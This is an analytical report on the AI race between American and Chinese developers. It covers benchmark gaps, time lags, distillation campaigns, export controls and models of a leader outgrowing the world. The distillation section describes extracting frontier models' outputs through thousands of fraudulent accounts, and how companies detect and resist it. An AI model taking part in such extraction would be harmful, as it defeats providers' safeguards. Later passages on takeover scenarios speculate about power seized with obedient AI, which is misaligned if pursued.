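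Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing when the leader passed each score. The 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index comes from a leaderboard. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on it and the best Chinese model had about 40 fewer, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If the scale works like chess ratings, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the American one about 56% of the time. On this measure, the gap had grown from 0.4% in February 2025, despite the headline about near-parity.

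CAISI's scale also works like chess ratings, but it measures success at tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. Two models can answer everyday questions in ways that please users almost equally and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3% in October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. They used the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. If the scores are percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more marks than Anthropic's. Part of the 28% gap on Artificial Analysis's index in late November came from newly added tests on which Chinese models do badly,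 such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

### How long leaders have stayed in front

GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch reports that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The next table shows how the lead passed from company to company, using scores Epoch published in spring 2026.

| Company in front | Models | From | Top score | Time in front |
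|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 12 weeks |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 11 December 2025 | 155.9 | 10 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 5 March 2026 | 159.4 | At least 12 weeks |

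The lead changed hands six times in eight months, but several of these changes are well within the margin of error. Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.2 points, and each score is uncertain by several points. In an edition of the index from a few months earlier, GPT-5.2 scored below Gemini 3 Pro, so by that edition's scores OpenAI would not have regained the lead in December. It is safer to conclude that several American companies have been almost level than that any of them was ahead in a particular week.

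By contrast, every record-holder in Epoch's data from 2023 to May 2026 came from the same country, the United States. The Chinese model Kimi K3 seemed to threaten this lead in July, when it came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer ones, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A ranking taken just after a follower's release therefore shows the follower at its highest position.

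### Has the level gap widened while the lag stayed the same?

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A follower that stays the same number of months behind should therefore trail by almost twice as many points. At 14 points a year, roughly scaling01's estimate for OpenAI, a 7-month lag is a gap of about 8 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier pace.

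The actual gaps have been less regular. The figures below come from different editions of Epoch's index, and the last row uses scaling01's early estimate for Kimi K3. The lags follow Epoch's rule for Chinese models.

| Date | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model | Level gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Yi-34B, 117.4 | GPT-4, 126.0 | 8.6 points | 8 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | o1, 142.8 | 3.5 points | About 4 months |
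| 16 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 8.7 points | 8 months |
| 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 points | 6 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 4.5 points | 5 months |

Both measures fell, rose and fell again. Timing explains some of this, since a new Chinese model was released or announced on three of the five dates. But the table doesn't support the idea that the lag stays steady while the level gap keeps widening. GPT-4 was such a large jump that the level gap was already almost 9 points in 2023, when progress was slower.

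The indexes also disagree on the trend. CAISI's data for April showed the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis's showed a fairly constant gap. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's. A few years of data with occasional large jumps aren't enough to tell which trend is right. So far neither side has pulled decisively ahead, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks that American companies have far more resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities".

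Catch-up time is harder to measure because the leader hasn't stopped advancing. The nearest substitute is scaling01's projection of when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The central estimate is March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. This assumes that Chinese models keep improving at their recent pace. If part of that pace comes from learning from American models, catching up would take longer once the leader stopped.

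### What released models leave out

These comparisons rely almost entirely on models that companies have released. Epoch's index can include only models with enough public test scores, and Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. The best released model at that time scored 156.6, so Anthropic may have been using a model about four months ahead of anything the public could test. Anthropic released a model with a similar score, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The February version of Mythos Preview may not have been as good as the one announced in April, and other companies may have had unreleased models too.

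A hidden model immediately adds to the level gap and the catch-up time, but it doesn't affect the time lag while the follower is still well below it, as Kimi K3 was below Mythos Preview in July. What matters for the lag is how long each side waits before releasing its models:

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the leader waits three and a half months to release a model and the follower waits one month, a measured lag of 5 months is really 7.5. The leader's delay is the interval in which a firm can gain ground unseen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. No one outside the companies knows the typical delays, although scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month for American companies.

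Government testers have a little more access than the public. CAISI's July report included Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on the test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. But companies decide what to show testers, and usually show them a model only once it is finished.

Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can afford to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, but scaling01 considers Kimi K3's reasoning less efficient than that of American models. A country with more chips could use many more copies for research, even if the follower's best model scored just as high.

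## How AI know-how spreads and what could slow it

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the leading American companies while using far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by using it more efficiently.

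Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if the follower's are larger than the leader's. If both sides learn a trick that halves the cost of training, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent better methods faster than leaders. A shortage of chips pushes followers to try risky ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger models. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed both the modern language model and the reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. Followers therefore depend heavily on what they can learn from leaders.

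### Repeating a breakthrough

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its reasoning model, with about a tenth of the compute that went into o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also heard that Anthropic had reasoning working about two weeks after the announcement. If so, the real lag was probably longer than two weeks, because OpenAI would have finished o1 some time before announcing it.

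Academics came close to repeating another breakthrough with much less money. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months a small university team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design and few details of how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

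Knowing that something can be done shortens the search for a way to do it. Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate methods, one of which works, and each takes a month to test. On average it finds the right one after 5.5 months. If the leader's announcement rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to 2 months. The announcement also removes doubt about whether any of the methods works. Without the announcement, the laboratory might have given up after three failures or assigned only a couple of people to the problem.

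The follower still has to train a model once it has found the method. If training takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, hints cut the total in the example from 8.5 months to 5 but can't bring it below three. Meanwhile, the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own search.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

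In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". In the strict sense, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary text supplies only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

A rival usually sees only the words the teacher outputs, so it trains its student on finished answers. These are still valuable because a good solution to a hard problem lays out each step, and the rival doesn't have to go through the failed attempts. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further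 train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models built on Qwen, using about 800,000 examples with roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total. The table gives the scores of R1 and four distilled models on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

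| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The amount of compute that distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses most of it on AIME. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

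Broader comparisons point to a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the saving from distillation alone was at most sixfold. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters, only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. If it cut compute needs fourfold, and only the follower benefited, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold.

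A small model distilled from a larger one loses some of the larger model's knowledge, and OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse at recalling facts. Reasoning in many different settings also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a company trying to catch up needs its own practice tasks and a lot of its own compute. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. He is roughly right about companies that only imitate, but a company can also use distillation to get close to the leader cheaply and spend the savings on its own research.

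### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, so learning from a released model can begin almost at once.

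If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion tokens, which might have improved particular skills but probably wouldn't account for a whole model.

The counts then grew much larger. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Better detection may explain some of the increase. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

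Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so its answers could have shaped only the end of Kimi K3's training. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. They may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models.

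Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when AP asked about the agencies' claims. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice, according to the state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

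Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. SCSP, an American think tank, shares Anthropic's concern, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts and that test scores can't show whether gains came from distillation or Chinese engineering. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. The exchanges very probably happened on a large scale, but how much of the catch-up they explain is still a matter of opinion.

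### Staff, papers and open models

Researchers who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, which can help either leaders or followers. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while many more have left universities for companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help leaders more than followers, although one well-placed person can still help a follower a great deal, as Samuel Slater did in cotton spinning.

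Published research also benefits both sides. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission of the US Congress, Luong (2026) points out that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). DeepSeek didn't invent the design that uses only part of a large model for each token, but its R1 model helped to popularise it, and the design is now standard in leading models.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies also build directly on Chinese models. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. This borrowing mostly helps smaller American developers. The leaders have less to learn from a model weaker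 than their own, though they can still adopt its more efficient methods.

### What a thief gets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. The conviction does not establish how much time the documents could have saved a rival. The agencies' September advisory concerns models' answers rather than stolen weights.

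Documents like these might help a follower build its next model. Stolen weights would give it the leader's current model, which it could run immediately if it had suitable chips, but not the data, software or experience used to make it. In the earlier example of the gap equation, where the gap settles at 20 units, stealing the leader's model would cut the gap to zero. The gap would then grow back to 5 units after one year and 9 after two, because the theft would not change the follower's research or learning.

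The example may understate what the thief gains. With the stolen weights, the thief can see all of the model's probabilities and so can distil it in the strict sense, and the leader can't cut off access. The thief could also train the model further or use it to help with research. A follower that distils through the leader's public service gains less each time, but it can do so again with each new release.

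### The compute gap and export controls

Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion. According to Luong, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 calculations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so that comparison probably exaggerates how much computing a follower needs. Nobody has measured the gap well, so "tenfold" is only a rough figure.

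Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has not changed much and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow over the next two or three years because of export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips. It is much less sure about later years.

Chinese companies had partly avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, Moonshot trains mainly on chips rented abroad and expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them all. The longer interval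 would add about six months to its lag just before each release.

Anthropic argues that the controls also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to train on millions of answers. That must be true of the largest campaigns. But a few billion tokens were enough to distil much of R1's reasoning into small models, and training on that many takes very little compute by a frontier developer's standards.

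### How quickly a given capability becomes cheap

A follower can also wait, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling after someone first reaches it. Earlier research on models from 2012 to 2023 found that it fell about threefold a year, counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training.

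For each score on Artificial Analysis's index, the MIRI researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

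Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results for individual scores ranged from almost no fall to more than 19,000-fold a year, which he saw as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models had inflated the estimates. When the researcher removed them, the higher estimate fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. It is harder to correct for developers tuning newer models to the tests, or for reasoning models that use less compute in training partly because they use more to answer questions. Still, Shah agreed that threefold was too low, and his own forecast for one DeepSeek model's score implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

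These rates seem to contradict Epoch AI's judgement that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. They are easier to reconcile once we convert them into time. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for a particular model, and the compute needed to match that model falls r-fold a year. The follower can match it after

wait in years = ln(10)/ln(r)

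| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 37 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 10 months |

By the time the follower has matched the old model, the leader has a better one. Efficiency gains, even at 60-fold a year, don't get the follower to the frontier, but they keep its lag short. The lag is shorter still if both sides' compute is growing, because a tenth of the leader's budget today is more than a tenth of what it spent on its older model. If compute grows threefold a year and the amount needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, the follower would stay about 7 months behind. That matches the average lag Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, but the inputs are so uncertain that the agreement may be luck.

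The table also gives a rough idea of how long export controls can delay followers. Widening the compute gap from tenfold to thirtyfold adds a year to the wait at the old rate of progress, but only three to five months at MIRI's rates. The delay would be longer if leaders could use their extra chips to run many copies of their best models as researchers.

### Holding back the strongest models

A leader can protect its newest model by releasing it late, selling it only to chosen customers or blocking anyone who seems to be distilling it. Anthropic waited two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview to release a comparable model to the public, so most outsiders could not train on answers of that quality during that time. Such a delay can postpone distillation by two months at most, and it does not slow the follower's own research.

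There is some evidence that defences against distillation work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, a case of distillation. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, found its defences too strong and turned to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months before Fable 5. But if the US agencies are right that Moonshot obtained a lot of data from Fable 5, the same defences failed against another company.

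By November, better safeguards against distillation seemed to be causing delays. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5 partly because of them, and that the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company claims that a new design makes it as good as models three or four times larger. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that DeepSeek was also struggling now that American companies hide more of their models' reasoning.

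These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for a late model. The chip rule also arrived while the safeguards were tightening, so their effects are hard to separate. In autumn 2026, estimates put the lag at six or seven months for one pair of models, slightly longer than the five or six months estimated in early summer but well within the usual range. The restrictions have probably delayed some followers by a few months, but it is too early to say whether the lag has grown permanently. Moonshot's switch suggests that one company's safeguards do little if rivals sell equally good models with weaker safeguards.

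Closed research has a similar limit. The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so followers take longer to find methods that work. But RoseTTAFold and the quick successors to o1 show that an outline of a method and proof that it works can be enough for followers to start. To hide even those, a leader would have to keep the model itself secret, and then it couldn't sell the model to help pay for the next one.

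## Projections for a leader with advanced AI, and the parameter values they need

Better safeguards and tighter chip rules have probably delayed some AI followers by a few months. At today's rate of economic growth, a few months would hardly change the balance between countries, but they might matter a great deal if AI made growth many times faster. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could then outgrow all the others. Such a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

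### How a larger economy could pull away

Davidson imagines AI and robots that can do all the work people do. He argues that a country could make its growth superexponential by spending its output on more AI and robots, so a larger economy would pull away from a smaller one. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Suppose one side starts with 60% of world output and 3% annual growth, while the other starts with 40% and 2%. If each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output and neither learns from the other, the larger side reaches 90% of world output after 31 years. By then its output has grown 16-fold and is doubling every 17 months. Davidson likewise thinks one side could dwarf the other only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow doubling in weeks.

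The leader would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster together. The United States has about a quarter, but with its allies it has more than half. The leader would also have to accept a temporary loss when it gave up imports it couldn't quickly replace. Davidson suggests it might avoid this loss by threatening to stop trading unless it got terms that let it keep pulling ahead. Finally, it would have to stop its technology from spreading.

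Allies might hesitate to join such a bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks countries might join anyway if they shared an ideology such as democracy, or could use AI to make binding promises not to split. A single country wouldn't have this problem, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

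### Why technology would spread by default

Davidson is least sure that a leader could block diffusion. AI would supply a huge amount of thinking, which is worth more when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build better robots with existing German machines. If several American companies compete for this business, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit. The robots then build more robots in Germany, so the next generation of technology is also spread around the world from the start.

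To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales and risk losing those customers to Chinese AI companies. Shutting other democracies out of trade would also offend many Americans. Davidson thinks a determined effort is most likely if a US-led bloc extends its chip controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. Such an effort might also happen if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

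American companies might still capture most of the gains by buying foreign factories, or by instructing their AI systems not to help customers copy American technology. Britain's failure to keep its machines and skilled workers at home supports Davidson's expectation that technology will spread. But an AI company can monitor what its customers ask, whereas Britain could not watch how a buyer used a spinning machine.

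### Leaks without human researchers

Kokotajlo disagreed that blocking diffusion would take a large effort. He argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced human researchers, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the research staff. He expected it to be easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. A leader with better AI would also be harder to hack.

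Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but he thought they accounted for only a small part of diffusion. He expected selling and publishing to matter more, as they had with OpenAI's o1, and thought a leader would still have good reasons to sell.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how quickly followers could copy the leader's products after buying them. Kokotajlo expected human engineers to take as long as ever to reverse-engineer a product. If the leader's research ran 100 times faster than before, the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and he saw no reason why copying should speed up less than inventing, since a copier starts with clues.

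Much therefore depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. He estimated that it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. Copying might then be too slow to help the followers.

Even so, Davidson saw ways for followers to recover. Software progress might stop years before robots had transformed industry, which would give followers time to get equally good AI and catch up. If two American AI projects were equally advanced, foreign companies could use the best AI from either. A company like ASML, whose machines would be hard to replace, could wait six months and work with the runner-up unless the leader offered it a large share of the profits.

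Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy out ASML's suppliers or get around ASML some other way. He also expected industrial growth to start so early and go so fast that a six-month lead would be enough. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with that lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

So far, AI followers seem to have learned mainly from released models, published research and announcements, which supports Davidson. But Kokotajlo expects the leader to keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best. No AI company has yet done that long enough to show how much it would slow followers.

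### One company against the world

Blocking diffusion would be easier for a single company than for a country, because a company wouldn't have to stop domestic competitors from selling abroad. Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, and then keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. Before the monopoly ended, it would have to build up more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than everyone else combined.

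Forethought puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months to multiply it. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion. The table shows how the result changes with the doubling time if the rest of the world's capital stays fixed.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
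|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimated that the doubling time would be about a year soon after AI matched human workers, so he thought the company was unlikely to succeed. He later added that it would be better to start from the much stronger AI that might exist after a burst of software progress, which makes faster doubling more plausible. At his original estimate, though, the monopoly would have to last more than eight years.

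### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leading country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically.

A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of those resources, which would leave its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from arriving first. Davidson considers this plausible but does not try to settle the question.

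A leader could make a temporary lead permanent even if it claimed resources in space only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose a leader with 90% of world output reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. Its followers will eventually reach the same limits and catch up. But if the leader has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it will keep them after its technological advantage is gone.

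### A six-month lead in Gan's model

Davidson gives no figure for how fast technology would spread, but Gan's model implies one. In the model, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The model covers the 18 months in which the leader's AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering (a capability of 0) to surpassing human scientists in every field (a capability of 1). Over this period, better AI makes research ten times as fast for a given amount of computing power, and computing power doubles every six months.

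The assumed lag and catch-up time imply a diffusion rate of 10.6% of the capability gap per month. They also imply that the follower's own research would be 13% as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability. These assumptions and the 18-month figure come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo.

With a follower that weak, the leader could cut research from 50% to 0.86% of its computing power and still never lose its lead. If it cut research to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

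Gan's main concern is what happens when one or both countries slow down. His equations also show what happens if neither does.

| | Start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 0 | 1 |
| Follower's capability | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Level gap | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Time lag | 6 months | About 5 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader halts | 12 months | About 9.5 months |

The level gap grows about elevenfold, while the lead in time shrinks. At the end, the leader's AI surpasses every human scientist and the follower's is about a third of the way there, but if the leader halted, it would have less than ten months to use its advantage before the follower caught up.

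Gan also varies how much of the follower's progress comes from its own research, while keeping the initial lag at six months.

| Speed of follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100%, with the leader's computing power | None | 4.4 months |

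The last follower needs 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has more computing power than the leader had at that stage.

In the main version of the model, halving the diffusion rate adds about three months to the catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds a month and a half.

Losing the lead during a pause need not be permanent either. Suppose both countries agree to pause for 36 months and the follower secretly carries on. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to learn from. If the leader restarts on schedule, it still reaches a capability of 1 first, in month 39.6.

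### Is AI research feeding on itself yet?

Both Davidson and Gan assume that AI speeds up further progress. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did not yet work fully autonomously in any area.

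Anthropic built this measure from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It measures how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster the work goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by only about a third. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review had already become the company's next constraint, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

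AI has also had trouble improving on work that people have already refined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version volunteers had spent a long time improving. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% of extra speed, so $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%.

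### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when AI needs less computing power to reach the same capability. The parameter e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capability index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

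Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so r is 1. They estimate c at 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive, or about 9% more per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

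That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point, too little to meet even the lower threshold.

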